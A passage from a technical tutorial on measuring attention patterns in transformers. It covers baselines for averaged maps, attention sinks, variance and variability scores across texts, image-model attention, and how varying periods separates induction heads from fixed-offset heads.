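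**Mean received by each source** discards the destination, so it can't distinguish a token that every later token attends to a little from one that a few attend to strongly. It also depends on the divisor. Wu and colleagues' measure of sinks divides by the number of destinations that the mask allows to attend to the source. *Emergent Structure in the Marginal Attention Space of Language Models* (Maiorca, Nelson and Locatello, 2026) divides by the full length, which lowers the figures for late tokens, but then removes the average at each of 50 relative positions.

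Researchers often summarize this curve by its first value, the attention on the first token. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) compares two softmax models, one with a gate on its attention. The gated model put less attention on its first token but relied more heavily on the end of its context, so a low first value is not evidence that a model uses the middle of its context.

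**The profile of one destination** keeps the most detail and avoids the dilution effect, but it doesn't show how other destinations behave. *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models* plots the row for token 500 in GPT-2's first layer, where one head's weights peak at the nearest tokens.

**Mean attention distance** reduces a head to one number and discards the shape of its attention pattern. A head that splits its weight equally between the current token and the first token has the same mean distance as one that spreads its weight evenly over all tokens up to the current one. Vig and Belinkov left out the first token, which received 57% of all attention in GPT-2 small, and divided by the remaining weight. They found the greatest distances in the deepest layers. The highest mean for any head was 14.2 tokens, in a head that matches words in repeated phrases. An even spread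 over a 28-token sentence would give 6.75. *Latest Exact Match Attention* (2026), which tests a new kind of attention, instead plots the full distribution of distances for each head. Most heads attend over short distances, and later layers contain more heads that attend far back.

### Removing the baseline from a small map

Take one head and two texts of four tokens. In the first text, the rows for destinations 2, 3 and 4 are (0.8, 0.2), (0.1, 0.7, 0.2) and (0.1, 0.1, 0.7, 0.1). In the second, they are (0.6, 0.4), (0.3, 0.5, 0.2) and (0.5, 0.1, 0.3, 0.1). The table gives the averages, with each average divided by the even share $1/i$ in brackets:

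| Destination | Source 1 | Source 2 | Source 3 | Source 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 (1.0) | | | |
| 2 | 0.70 (1.4) | 0.30 (0.6) | | |
| 3 | 0.20 (0.6) | 0.60 (1.8) | 0.20 (0.6) | |
| 4 | 0.30 (1.2) | 0.10 (0.4) | 0.50 (2.0) | 0.10 (0.4) |

The weight on the previous token falls from 0.70 to 0.60 to 0.50 as the text goes on, but its ratio to an even share rises from 1.4 to 1.8 to 2.0, so the fall in raw weight does not show a weakening preference. The largest raw value in the map, 1.00, is uninformative about preference because the first token can attend only to itself.

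The mean attention weights at offsets 0 to 3 are 0.40, 0.60, 0.15 and 0.30, against 0.52, 0.36, 0.29 and 0.25 for a head that spreads its attention evenly over the available positions. Averaging by offset therefore preserves the peak at offset 1. The mean attention distance shows the pattern much less clearly. It is 0.825 tokens, against 0.75 for even attention, because the weight on the first token makes up for the low weight on the other distant positions.

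Subtracting the even share, instead of dividing by it, measures how much attention the head has moved. In row 4 the excess over 0.25 is +0.05, −0.15, +0.25 and −0.15. The positive values add up to 0.30, so the head has moved 30% of its attention away from an even spread. Ratios are harder to compare between rows because the largest possible ratio in row $i$ is $i$. But subtraction makes patterns in long texts hard to see. In row 1,000, a source with five times its even share has an excess of only 0.004. For a model with a fixed distance penalty such as ALiBi, the penalty's own curve should replace $1/i$ in both calculations.

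If a sink takes much of the weight, we can drop the first source, rescale the rest of each row to sum to one and compare the result with $1/(i-1)$. The result depends on whether we average or rescale first. In row 4, averaging first puts 0.71 on the previous token, while rescaling each text first puts 0.69 there. The gap grows when texts differ more in how much weight the sink takes, because averaging first gives more influence to texts with a weak sink. *Which Attention Heads are like the Human Head?* (2026) averages over 25 trials, rescales, and then subtracts each position's mean over eight kinds of prompt, which leaves only the differences between those kinds.

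The same arithmetic works on a current language model. In *Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models*, Oskin (2026) measured attention in all 1,024 heads of Mistral-7B on 100 windows of 2,048 tokens from four novels. About 60% of the attention went to sinks, which he defined broadly to include the first 64 positions and line breaks. The table shows his shares of the remaining attention spread over the tokens available to a destination in the middle of the window. An even share there would be about 0.10% per token.

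| Tokens back | Share of non-sink attention | Tokens available | Share per token | Ratio to even share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (itself) | 7.2% | 1 | 7.2% | 69 |
| 1 | 8.1% | 1 | 8.1% | 78 |
| 2 to 8 | 18.1% | 7 | 2.6% | 25 |
| 9 to 16 | 6.4% | 8 | 0.80% | 8 |
| 17 to 64 | 12.7% | 48 | 0.26% | 2.5 |
| 65 or more | 35.7% | 895 | 0.04% | 0.4 |

The shares add up to 88% because Oskin assigned the rest to categories such as repeated words and sentence openings, regardless of position. The ratios are therefore approximate, but they still fall by a factor of about 200 from the previous token to the distant ones. Mistral-7B uses RoPE, which gives random queries and keys no preferred offset, so most of this decay probably comes from training. The shares alone don't show how much of the decay depends on the words.

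The raw shares could give the opposite impression. More than a third of the non-sink attention goes to tokens at least 65 positions back, and Oskin found that distant content words were the largest category for 490 of the 1,024 heads. Both figures are large partly because so many tokens are far away.

### Diagonals, columns and blocks

A bright line parallel to the main diagonal means that a head attends at a fixed offset. Cheng and colleagues averaged maps over 500 long prompts, each cut to 6,000 tokens, and left out positions 1 to 4 to keep attention sinks from dominating. Qwen2.5-7B, Llama 3 8B and Gemma 7B all had heads with a mean weight of at least 0.1 at an offset below 5. At this length, a head that spread its attention evenly would average about 0.0014 at offset 1, so the weights in these heads are at least 70 times that baseline.

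They also found lines at offsets above 1,000, with mean weights of around 0.001. This is about 2.5 times the baseline at offset 1,000, where a head that spread its attention evenly would average about 0.0004. The sharpness of these lines makes them convincing, because the baseline changes very little from one diagonal to the next and so can't produce a narrow peak.

**A bright column** means that many destinations attend to the same source. A column in an averaged map is usually a sink, because it must be at the same position in every text. The effect is strong enough to require special engineering in large models. In *MiniMax Sparse Attention*, Lai, Xu and colleagues (2026) describe a 109-billion-parameter model that selects blocks of 128 tokens to attend to. Nearly every query selected one early block, so they had to divide the work on that block among many processors. A column that appears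 in single maps but vanishes from the average follows a token whose position varies between texts, such as a full stop.

**Broad decay** needs the most caution because the mask, an ALiBi penalty, training and badly handled packing can all produce it. You can rule out the mask by checking a single row, and packing by checking how the windows were built.

**Square blocks along the diagonal** suggest that tokens attend within a segment, such as a sentence. *Automated Attention Pattern Discovery at Scale in Large Language Models* (2026) finds blocks of various sizes in individual maps, but not when the input is random noise, and suggests that they mark heads doing meaningful computation. Averaging usually removes the blocks because sentences end at different places in different texts. The blocks remain if the boundaries line up, as they did when Chowdhury changed the topic every 300 tokens. Blocks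 in an averaged map are therefore a reason to check the corpus for a shared layout or a document mask.

A single head can combine these shapes. *Improving Chain-of-Thought for Logical Reasoning via Attention-Aware Intervention* (2026) scores every head of Qwen3-8B for diagonal, vertical and horizontal structure, and some heads score high on all three.

The ratio to an average region also works for images. *DeCoRAG* (2026) averaged attention maps over 500 images in a model that reads figures from scientific papers and found a persistent bright spot in the top-left corner. In a smaller test on 100 images, the corner received about 3.5 times the attention density of an average region.

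### What averaging over heads or layers removes

The calculations so far keep the heads separate. Averaging over heads first can cancel real patterns completely. Suppose that, at the eighth token, one head gives a weight of 0.25 to each of the four nearest positions and another gives 0.25 to each of the four farthest. Their average is 0.125 everywhere, which is the uniform baseline, even though neither head attends uniformly.

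Weaker cancellation occurs in practice. *Efficient Hallucination Detection for LLMs Using Uncertainty-Aware Attention Heads* (2025) reports that certain heads attend more to the previous token when a model's answer is correct than when it is wrong. Averaging over all the heads in the layer largely hid this difference. In Oskin's census, layer-level figures also hid a difference among heads. The share of non-sink attention going to nearby tokens stayed between 48% and 57% at every depth, so a plot by layer is nearly flat, but the heads that best predict the next word by copying from an earlier occurrence of the current word were concentrated in layers 15 to 22.

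Grouping heads before averaging is a reasonable compromise. *Inference-time Alignment via Sparse Junction Steering* (2026) ranks heads by mean attention distance and averages the maps of the most local heads, for example the lowest 30%, separately from the rest. However, the quality of the groups depends on the ranking, and a head that divides its attention between itself and the first token would count as fairly long-range.

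Whether to average over heads depends on what we want to keep. Maiorca and colleagues studied 67 language models and 850 documents, averaging attention over heads but keeping each document separate. They weighted attention by the size of the vector that the head takes from each token. After they removed the effect of position, each model's ranking of the tokens in a document had a correlation of 0.87 with the other models' consensus for that document and 0.02 with the consensus for a different document. The pattern that remains after removing position is therefore specific to the text, and an averaged attention map cancels almost all of it by averaging over texts.

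### Early cases where training produced the pattern

Some of the clearest averaged maps come from older and smaller models, where a pattern has fewer possible causes. In *ConViT*, d'Ascoli, Touvron and colleagues (2021) studied DeiT, a vision transformer that treats image patches as tokens. DeiT has no causal mask, so attention is not diluted along the sequence, and it learns its position vectors.

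The attention maps of the first and tenth layers, averaged over 100 images, looked essentially random before training. After training, most first-layer heads attended to the patch itself and its immediate surroundings, while heads in the tenth layer attended across the image. The untrained network did not show this locality, so training must have produced it. Averaging over more images would not have smoothed the untrained maps, because the random weights and position vectors are the same for every image. Smoothing them would require averaging over several random initializations.

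The researchers also tracked the mean attention distance, measured in patches across the image and averaged over 1,024 images. In DeiT, it fell in all 12 layers during the first few epochs, then stayed low in the lower layers and rose again in the upper ones. The researchers set most layers of their own model, ConViT, to attend locally from the start. Its attention distance grew during training but ended below DeiT's. Part of ConViT's final locality is therefore left over from its design, which a map of the finished model could not have shown.

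Dancette and Cord (2022), in *Dynamic Query Selection for Fast Visual Perceiver*, trained an image classifier in which 64 learned queries, not tied to particular patches, attend to 64 patches. Averaged over the validation images, each query's map concentrated on a single patch. With only 16 queries, each map covered a larger region.

With artificial data, we can know in advance which pattern a model should learn. In *Transformers on Markov Data*, Rajaraman, Bondaschi and colleagues (2024) trained small transformers on Markov chains, sequences in which the next symbol depends only on the last $k$ symbols. For $k = 1$, a good strategy is to find earlier occurrences of the current symbol and count what followed them. A two-layer model can do this if its first layer copies information about the previous symbol into each position and its second layer attends to positions whose predecessor matches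 the current symbol. The first layer should then learn to attend at offset 1.

In the map averaged over 100 sequences of length 128, the first-layer head of a two-layer model put nearly all its weight on the previous symbol at almost every position. A head with uniform attention would give that symbol a weight of 0.1 at the tenth position. Because no weight can exceed one, an average this close to one also limits how much the individual maps can vary. If the mean is 0.95, at most 10% of the sequences can have a weight of 0.5 or less. A mean of 0.5 doesn't limit them in this way, since the head could give 0.5 on every sequence, or 0 on half of them and 1 on the rest. Distinguishing these cases requires a measure of spread. Some heads did vary with the sequence for $k = 2$ and $k = 3$, and Rajaraman and colleagues suspect that training had not quite finished.

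Their theory also includes a case in which a smooth gradient is useful. They proved that a three-layer model with one head per layer can keep track of the last $k$ symbols, whereas the obvious method uses $k$ heads, one for each offset. In their construction, the first layer's weight doubles with each step back over the last $k$ symbols. Every sum of distinct powers of two is unique, so the total determines which symbol was at each position. Weights that halve with each step back would encode the same information. Over those $k$ symbols, the averaged map of a head with halving weights would look like that of an ALiBi head with a steep slope and equal dot products.

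## Measuring how far attention departs from its average

Two heads can have the same averaged map but work differently. For example, at the last token of an eight-token text, one head might give each of the eight sources a weight of 0.125, whatever the text. Another might put all its weight on a single source that depends on the words, picking each position equally often over many texts. Both heads average 0.125 at every position. The standard deviation of the weight on a given source across texts is 0 for the first head, because its weights never change. In the second head, that weight is 1 in an eighth of the texts and 0 in the rest, so its standard deviation is $\sqrt{0.125 \times 0.875} = 0.331$.

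It therefore helps to compute a second map alongside the averaged one, with a standard deviation for each pair of positions over the $M$ texts:

$$\sigma_{ij} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m}\left(A^{(m)}_{ij}-\bar A_{ij}\right)^2}.$$

Computing the variance $\sigma_{ij}^2$ needs only one more running sum per head, because the variance is the mean of the squared weights minus the square of the mean weight.

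In the earlier pair of four-token texts, the last row of the averaged map was (0.30, 0.10, 0.50, 0.10), with standard deviations of (0.2, 0, 0.2, 0). The 0.50 on the previous token is the average of weights of 0.7 and 0.3, so the largest entry in that row is also one of the two that vary most between the texts.

### Three spreads that share a name

"The variance of attention" can mean different things, depending on what varies and what stays fixed. The table gives the result for a uniform causal head, which ignores content, on eight tokens.

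| What varies | What stays fixed | Mean weight | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| The text | Destination 8 and any one source | 0.125 | 0 |
| The destination | An offset of 1 | 0.245 | 0.123 |
| The destination | Source 1 | 0.340 | 0.275 |

At an offset of 1, the weights fall from 1/2 at the second token to 1/8 at the eighth, and this variation alone makes the standard deviation half as large as the mean. A shaded band around a curve by offset may therefore reflect only the growing number of sources. Only the spread across texts, with both positions fixed, isolates the effect of content.

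Even that spread can mislead if the texts differ in something other than their words, as packed training windows do. In the earlier case of four-token documents with random boundaries, the weight at offset 0 in a given row of the window is 1, 1/2, 1/3 or 1/4 with equal probability. Its standard deviation across windows is 0.29, even though the head's attention doesn't depend on what the tokens are.

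### Splitting the total variance

We can put all the weights of one head into a single pool and ask how much of their variance each source of spread contributes. Let $P = n(n+1)/2$ be the number of permitted pairs, $\bar A$ the mean of all the weights and $\bar A(d)$ the mean at offset $d$. If every text has $n$ tokens, the total variance splits exactly into three parts:

$$\frac{1}{P}\sum_{i,j}\left(\bar A(i-j)-\bar A\right)^2 + \frac{1}{P}\sum_{i,j}\left(\bar A_{ij}-\bar A(i-j)\right)^2 + \frac{1}{P}\sum_{i,j}\sigma_{ij}^2.$$

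These are the parts due to offset, to absolute position once we know the offset, and to differences between texts. For eight tokens:

| Head | Total variance | Offset | Absolute position | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 0.026 | 20% | 80% | 0% |
| Previous token | 0.173 | 86% | 14% | 0% |
| One source, chosen by content | 0.173 | 3% | 12% | 85% |

The uniform head and the content-driven head have identical averaged maps and differ only in the remainder. The previous-token head has the same total variance as the content-driven head, so total variance alone can't show whether attention depends on content. The previous-token head's 14% arises because the first token has no predecessor and attends to itself. Removing the effect of source position before the effect of offset would change the sizes of the positional parts but not the remainder.

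Some studies subtract an average from the attention map and examine the remainder, which depends on the average they choose. *Physics of Language Models* subtracts only the mean at each offset, so the remainder includes effects of absolute position as well as content. When the paper shifts its target by one or two tokens on either side, the extra attention to the ends of grammatical units drops sharply. Absolute position changes little between neighbouring tokens, so it probably doesn't explain this extra attention. For an image model, *Common Objects Out of Context (COOCo)* (2025) subtracts each layer's average map over the whole dataset and keeps only the positive differences, because the model attended to the same patches in many images. This removes the effects of both offset and absolute position, but the paper averages over heads first. Adler, Byers and Crovella (2026), in *Attention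 Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation*, measure departures from an average over pairs of token types instead of pairs of positions.

### Why bright and dim entries are hard to compare

A standard deviation map tends to be bright where the averaged map is bright, for a purely arithmetical reason. Weights lie between 0 and 1, so the square of a weight is never larger than the weight itself. If the mean weight is $m$, the mean square is therefore at most $m$, and

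$$\sigma^2 \le m - m^2, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \sigma \le \sqrt{m(1-m)}.$$

For a given mean, an attention weight has its largest possible standard deviation only if it is always 0 or 1. This maximum is 0.5 for a mean of 0.5, about 0.10 for a mean of 0.01 and about 0.03 for a mean of 0.001. A standard deviation of 0.03 is therefore a small variation where the mean is high, but where the mean is 0.001, it means that the head attends to the source either almost completely or not at all.

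Dividing $\sigma$ by its bound puts all the entries on a scale from 0 to 1. Dividing the sum of a row's variances by $1-\sum_j \bar A_{ij}^2$ does the same for the whole row, giving 0 for the uniform head and 1 for the head that picks one source.

If a row of attention weights followed a Dirichlet distribution, a standard model for random weights that sum to one, a single number $c$ would fully describe its spread around the average. An entry with mean $m$ would have variance $m(1-m)/(c+1)$, with the same $c$ for every entry in the row. Li, Tai and colleagues fitted this distribution to heads in a 124-million-parameter language model in *When Can Attention Heads Be Statically Defined?* (2026), but samples from the fitted distribution differed visibly from real attention. A map of each entry's spread is therefore worth keeping alongside any summary.

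### Attention variability

Vig and Belinkov proposed a summary for a whole head, which they called attention variability:

$$V = \frac{\sum_m \sum_i \sum_{j \le i}\left|A^{(m)}_{ij}-\bar A_{ij}\right|}{2\sum_m \sum_i \sum_{j \le i} A^{(m)}_{ij}}.$$

If we count all the sources, every row sums to one and the denominator is twice the number of rows. The score is then the average over rows of

$$\frac{1}{2}\sum_{j\le i}\left|A^{(m)}_{ij}-\bar A_{ij}\right|,$$

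which is the total variation distance between a row and its average. The half is there because weight that leaves one source has to arrive at another, and the sum counts it twice. So the distance is the share of a row's weight that we would have to move to turn it into the averaged row. In the four-token example, the distances for the four rows are 0, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.2. The score is 0.10, meaning that a tenth of the weight is out of place in a typical row.

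The score runs from 0 to 1, but a head can't always reach 1. Given the averaged row, the expected distance is at most $1-\sum_j \bar A_{ij}^2$, which is never more than $1 - 1/i$ in row $i$. Averaged over the first ten rows, the score can't exceed 0.71. Scores can therefore be compared between heads over the same rows, but not between ten-token and thousand-token texts.

There are other ways to summarise the same spread. Li and colleagues rank heads by the plain variance, and compare this with a score based on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence of each row from its average. For one destination, the average divergence is

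$$\frac{1}{M}\sum_m \mathrm{KL}\left(A^{(m)}_i \,\|\, \bar A_i\right) = H(\bar A_i) - \frac{1}{M}\sum_m H\left(A^{(m)}_i\right),$$

where $H$ is the entropy, a measure of how evenly a row spreads its weight. The divergence is large if single rows are concentrated but their average is diffuse. For a destination with eight sources, the measures compare as follows:

| Head | Summed variance | Attention variability | KL score (bits) |
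|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Content picks four sources, 0.25 each | 0.125 | 0.50 | 1 |
| Content picks one source | 0.875 | 0.875 | 3 |

Both of the lower heads place their weight entirely according to content, yet their variances differ by a factor of seven because squaring shrinks small weights disproportionately. This distortion is much worse in long texts. For example, a head that spreads its weight evenly over 100 of 1,000 sources, chosen by content, has a summed variance of only 0.009 but a variability of 0.90.

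Across 118 heads in trained models, Li and colleagues found a rank correlation of −0.80 between variance and entropy, so diffuse heads tended to have low variance. The quarter of heads with the lowest variance placed 19% of their attention on the most recent 64 tokens, compared with 41% for other heads in the same layers. Low variance alone is therefore weak evidence that a head ignores content, because the head may simply spread its attention over many tokens.

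A high variability score is not evidence of learning, because an untrained head can have one too. Suppose an untrained head gives every source an independent random score from a normal distribution with variance 1, and the scores change with the tokens. In a long row, the ratio of each weight to its mean then follows a log-normal distribution, and the head's variability is $2\Phi(1/2)-1$, or about 0.38, where $\Phi$ is the standard normal distribution function. Smaller starting scores would lower this value, but the untrained copy of the model remains the right comparison.

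### What Vig and Belinkov found in GPT-2

Vig and Belinkov computed the score for all 144 heads of GPT-2 small on the first ten tokens of 10,000 Wikipedia sentences, leaving out attention to the first token.

Many heads in the first layers had low variability, which the researchers took as a sign that these heads follow position. They had expected such heads to match grammar poorly. To test this, they measured dependency alignment, the share of a head's attention that connects words in a direct grammatical relation. Two first-layer heads fit the expectation. One attends mainly to the current token and has an alignment of 0.04. The other spreads its attention roughly evenly over the earlier tokens and has an alignment of 0.10.

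The previous-token head described earlier, head 11 of layer 4, does not fit. Its alignment is 0.42 but its variability is only 0.004, meaning that about 0.4% of its weight outside the first token departed from the average. The chance that two tokens are grammatically related falls from 42% for neighbours to 7% at a distance of five tokens and 2% at ten, so any head that attends mostly to nearby tokens will show some alignment with grammar.

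The variability score uses a ten-token window, so it can't detect attention between tokens more than nine apart. The head that matches repeated phrases has a mean attention distance of 14.2 tokens, so the score misses much of what that head does. Vig and Belinkov note that positional patterns seemed consistent along the whole sentence. This makes low scores for positional heads more credible, but it doesn't address heads that respond to distant content.

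### What the sink does to the score

Excluding the first token can change a head's score from nearly the lowest possible to nearly the highest. Suppose a destination has eight sources, one of which is a sink. In 95% of texts the head puts all its weight on the sink, and in the other 5% it attends to one of the remaining seven sources, depending on content.

The mean weight is 0.95 on the sink and $0.05/7 = 0.0071$ on each of the others. If we count the sink, the variability is

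$$1 - 0.95^2 - 7 \times 0.0071^2 \approx 0.10.$$

If we leave out the sink, the numerator is $7 \times 2 \times 0.0071 \times 0.9929 = 0.0993$ and the denominator is $2 \times 0.05 = 0.1$, so the score is 0.99. The scores with and without the sink are both correct, but the first describes what the head usually does, which is very little, while the second describes the small part of the weight that the head moves elsewhere.

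This example also shows why Vig and Belinkov decided against variance. After they removed the first token, the remaining weights in many heads were nearly always close to zero, so the variance was tiny even if the head responded strongly to content. Here, each of the seven other sources has a variance of 0.007. If the head never used the sink and attended only to one of the seven each time, the variance would be 0.122, or 17 times as large, while the variability would be 0.86. The variability score avoids the problem of small weights by dividing by the remaining weight. They also rejected standard distances between probability distributions, since the remaining weights no longer sum to one. For the same reason, the score without the sink is no longer a total variation distance.

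However, a score near 1 without the sink may only show that content decides whether the head attends outside the sink, not where. For example, a version of Gemma's apostrophe head might attend one step back when it follows an apostrophe, in 5% of texts, and otherwise attend to the start marker. Its target outside the sink is always one step back, but its score without the sink is 0.95. To tell the two cases apart, we could take only the rows in which the head attends outside the sink, rescale them to sum to one without the sink, and compute their variability, which would be 0 for this head.

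Sinks are too common to treat as an exception. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) classifies 35% to 63% of heads as sink heads, depending on the model and data. In Vig and Belinkov's study, some GPT-2 heads gave the first token more than 97% of their attention. For such a head, a score without the sink describes less than 3% of the weight. It makes sense to report the score both with and without the sink, along with the sink's share of attention.

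### Models that attend in both directions

In an encoder such as BERT, every token can attend to the whole sentence. Yamagiwa, Yokoi and Shimodaira (2022), in *Improving word mover's distance by leveraging self-attention matrix*, therefore adapted the score by letting $j$ run over all tokens rather than only those up to $i$. They found high variability from the fifth layer onwards in BERT and in the related models SimCSE and RoBERTa.

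The change to the formula makes the score depend on sentence length in a new way. Under a causal mask, tokens after the destination don't affect its row. In an encoder, a uniform head gives each token a weight of one over the sentence length. If half the sentences have 10 tokens and half have 20, each of the first ten positions gets a weight of 0.10 in the short sentences and 0.05 in the long ones, and the head's variability is 0.083 instead of 0. A head that always attends to the last token would score much higher, even though its attention depends only on position. The safest remedy is to compute the score separately for each sentence length.

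Yamagiwa and colleagues used the score to choose layers for a measure of sentence similarity, expecting the more variable layers to carry more information about context. With word vectors from the input layer, using layers 5 to 12 instead of all 12 improved RoBERTa's paraphrase identification on both test sets, but improved BERT's on one and worsened it on the other. High variability may therefore be a reasonable first filter for layers that respond to context, but it doesn't reliably identify the most useful ones.

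### How many texts are enough

The number of texts needed depends on whether we want the whole map or just one number per head. With $M$ texts, the standard error of an entry in the averaged map is $\sigma_{ij}/\sqrt{M}$. For the head that picks one of eight sources, 32 texts give a standard error of 0.058 on a mean of 0.125, so the map would show bright and dim spots that are only sampling noise. Reducing the error to a tenth of the mean takes 700 texts for this head, and about 100,000 for a head that picks one of 1,000 sources.

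A score for a whole head needs far fewer texts because it pools so many entries, about 8.4 million in one map of a 4,096-token text. Li and colleagues used 32 such texts to rank their 144 heads by variance, once after a quarter of training and again halfway through. The two rankings had a correlation of about 0.96 in each of three training runs, and 30 or 31 of the 36 lowest-variance heads were the same both times. Sampling noise can't have changed the order much, unless the same texts produced the same errors in both rankings.

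Labels are less stable than rankings because a small change can move a head across a nearby threshold. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* uses each head's averaged attention to give it a label, such as "attends to the previous token", and finds that 77% to 87% of heads keep their label when the sample of texts changes.

Small samples also make attention look steadier than it is, because each text pulls the average towards itself. The expected variance is $1-1/M$ times its true value, and the same factor applies to the expected variability of a head that puts all its weight on one source. This halves the result with two texts, as in the four-token example, and lowers it by 3% with 32. Li and colleagues correct for this by dividing by $M-1$ instead of $M$. To put an error bar on any of these scores, we should resample whole texts, not single weights, because the weights in a row depend on one another.

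### Fixed and changing attention in image models

Images suit this kind of measurement because researchers usually resize them to the same dimensions, so every position exists in every input. *Speed-up of Vision Transformer Models by Attention-aware Token Filtering* (2025) counts how often each patch receives more than the average attention for its image. In the first layer of SigLIP, certain regions received above-average attention in all the images, but by the 27th layer the regions varied from image to image. Two other vision transformers showed the same first-layer regions, though less clearly.

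Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *How Does Attention Work in Vision Transformers?*, reached a similar conclusion with a different method. They ran 1,000 images through a model with 144 heads, kept only the strongest 1% of the weights in each map, and trained a network to group maps with similar shapes. Maps from any given lower-layer head tended to fall into the same group whatever the image. In one such head, every patch attends to the patch directly above it. Maps from higher-layer heads were scattered across groups. The paper links columns, where many patches attend to the same few, to content, whereas a column in the averaged map of a language model is usually a sink. These findings are compatible because the paper's columns appear in maps of single images and can move from one image to another.

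Guo, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *MoETok*, tested whether the spread across images says anything about what a query does. Their model compresses an image into the outputs of 256 learned queries, which can attend to any patch. For each query and layer, they calculate

$$V = \frac{\text{variance across images}}{\text{variance across images} + \|\text{mean map} - \text{uniform map}\|^2}$$

and then average over layers. Queries above 0.5 count as "content" queries and the rest as "detail" queries. In a standard version of the model, only two queries were above 0.5. A simple classifier that used just those two identified 67.0% of images correctly, against 67.7% for the other 254 together. When the researchers tried to reconstruct the images, the two content queries failed completely, and the other 254 did almost as well as the full set. The spread therefore picked out a real difference in function,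 without using any image labels.

Their ratio has a weakness that the variability score does not. If the mean map is exactly uniform, the second term in the denominator is zero, and the ratio is 1 for any variance above zero. A query that attends almost evenly, with tiny fluctuations, would then get the same score as one that picks a single patch by content. For queries near the uniform baseline, we'd also want to see the variance itself.

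### Attention that is the same for every query

Attention can depend strongly on the input and still be the same for every destination in that input. *GCNet* (Cao, Xu and colleagues, 2019) found this in non-local blocks, which are attention layers added to convolutional image networks. Each position in an image computes its own attention map, but the maps for different positions in the same image were almost identical.

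To measure this, Cao and colleagues averaged the distance between the attention maps of all pairs of positions in an image, using $(1-\cos)/2$, where $\cos$ is the cosine of the angle between two maps. In an object detection network with the most common type of block, the average distance was 0.402 between the vectors that entered the block and 0.020 between the attention maps, so positions with different inputs had nearly the same attention. Cao and colleagues describe the distances between maps as very small for all four types of block they tested. That seems too strong for one type, whose maps were 0.177 apart on average, because the distance between two attention maps can't exceed 0.5.

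Giving all positions one shared map hardly changed accuracy. The shared map still depends on the image, since the block computes it from the content of each source. A block like this would therefore have high attention variability across images and almost no spread across destinations. A previous-token head has the opposite pattern because each destination has a different target, but the targets are the same in every text. The two spreads therefore have to be measured separately.

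A follow-up, *Global Context Networks* (2020), reports the same tendency in many visual recognition tasks. *Disentangled Non-Local Neural Networks* (2020) offers an explanation. Part of each attention score is the product of the average query and the source's key, so this part is the same for every destination. If it dominates the score, the maps for different destinations coincide.

The training objective can also affect whether attention maps from different positions coincide. Park, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *What Do Self-Supervised Vision Transformers Learn?*, compared vision transformers trained without labels by two methods. Contrastive learning trains the model to give similar outputs for two altered versions of an image, while masked image modelling trains it to fill in hidden patches. In the later layers of the contrastive model, patches in different places attended to nearly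 the same object outline, whereas the masked model's patches mostly attended to their own surroundings. *A Theoretical Analysis of Self-Supervised Learning for Vision Transformers* (2024) proves a version of this contrast for a simplified model. Attention maps may also coincide in text models. *Boosting Explainability through Selective Rationalization in Pre-trained Language Models* (2025) finds that the attention rows of different tokens in BERT converge in the last layers.

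Park and colleagues measured the effect with normalised mutual information,

$$\frac{I(q,k)}{\sqrt{H(q)\,H(k)}},$$

where $q$ is a destination chosen at random and $k$ is a source drawn from its attention weights. It is 0 if all destinations have the same map. The numerator is the KL score from before, except that it averages over the destinations in one image instead of over texts.

We need a baseline before we can use this measure on a language model with a causal mask. A head that attends equally to all permitted sources scores 0 without a mask but 0.23 with a mask and eight tokens, because the mask gives each destination a different set of permitted sources.

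## Changing the text to separate position from content

An attention map that barely varies from text to text can still depend on content if the texts all have the same kind of content in the same places, as with Ran-Milo's trigger token and Chowdhury's topic changes. Adding more texts with the same layout doesn't separate the effects of position and content. To do that, we have to change the text so that the kind of content no longer depends on its position.

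### Induction heads and the period of the text

The best-studied case is the induction head, which finds an earlier copy of the current token and attends to the token that followed it. In a text that contains "Marie Curie" and later "Marie", the head attends from the second "Marie" to "Curie" and makes the model more likely to predict "Curie" next. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues argued in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) that such heads may account for most of a language model's ability to predict better as a text goes on.

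This is the two-layer mechanism that Rajaraman and colleagues described for Markov chains. A previous-token head in an earlier layer, which attends by position, records at "Curie" that the preceding token was "Marie". The induction head attends by content, so its query at the second "Marie" matches that record.

In a sequence of random tokens that repeats with period $L$, the earlier copy of the token at position $i$ is at $i - L$, and the token that followed it is at $i - L + 1$, so an ideal induction head attends at offset $L - 1$. If every text has the same period, the averaged map has a sharp stripe at that offset and no spread, even though the tokens differ between texts. A head that always attended $L - 1$ tokens back, whatever the tokens were, would produce the same map.

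Varying the period separates the two heads. The table shows the result for an ideal induction head that attends to the most recent match, when each period is equally common. It covers rows where every text has an earlier copy.

| Periods in the texts | Mean weight | Offsets that receive it | Standard deviation | Variability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1.00 | 19 | 0 | 0 |
| 20 and 21 | 0.50 | 19 and 20 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
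| 20 to 29 | 0.10 | 19 to 28 | 0.30 | 0.90 |

The head does the same thing in all three cases, but its variability score goes from the lowest possible value to nearly the highest. A head with a fixed offset of 19 would score 0 in every row of the table.

The same ambiguity can also affect what a model learns during training. Kawata, Song and colleagues (2025), in *From Shortcut to Induction Head*, trained small transformers on sequences in which a trigger token appears twice, and the model has to output the token that followed it the first time (the answer). There are $\ell$ filler tokens before the first trigger and another $\ell$ between the answer and the second trigger, so the answer is at position $\ell + 2$ and the second trigger at $2\ell + 3$. A model can therefore get every training example right by attending to the halfway position, without matching the trigger to its earlier occurrence.

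Unequal gaps expose this shortcut. With $\ell = 3$, the second trigger is at position 9 and the answer at position 5. If we put one filler token in the first gap and five in the second, the second trigger is still at position 9 but the answer moves to position 3. A head that still attends to position 5 is following position.

A one-layer model trained only on $\ell = 3$ learned a strong link from position 9 to position 5. When $\ell$ varied from 3 to 8, matching by content became dominant. Kawata and colleagues proved that in a simplified version of training, the outcome depends on the ratio

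$$R = \frac{\max_\ell \, q_\ell/\ell}{\sum_\ell q_\ell/\ell},$$

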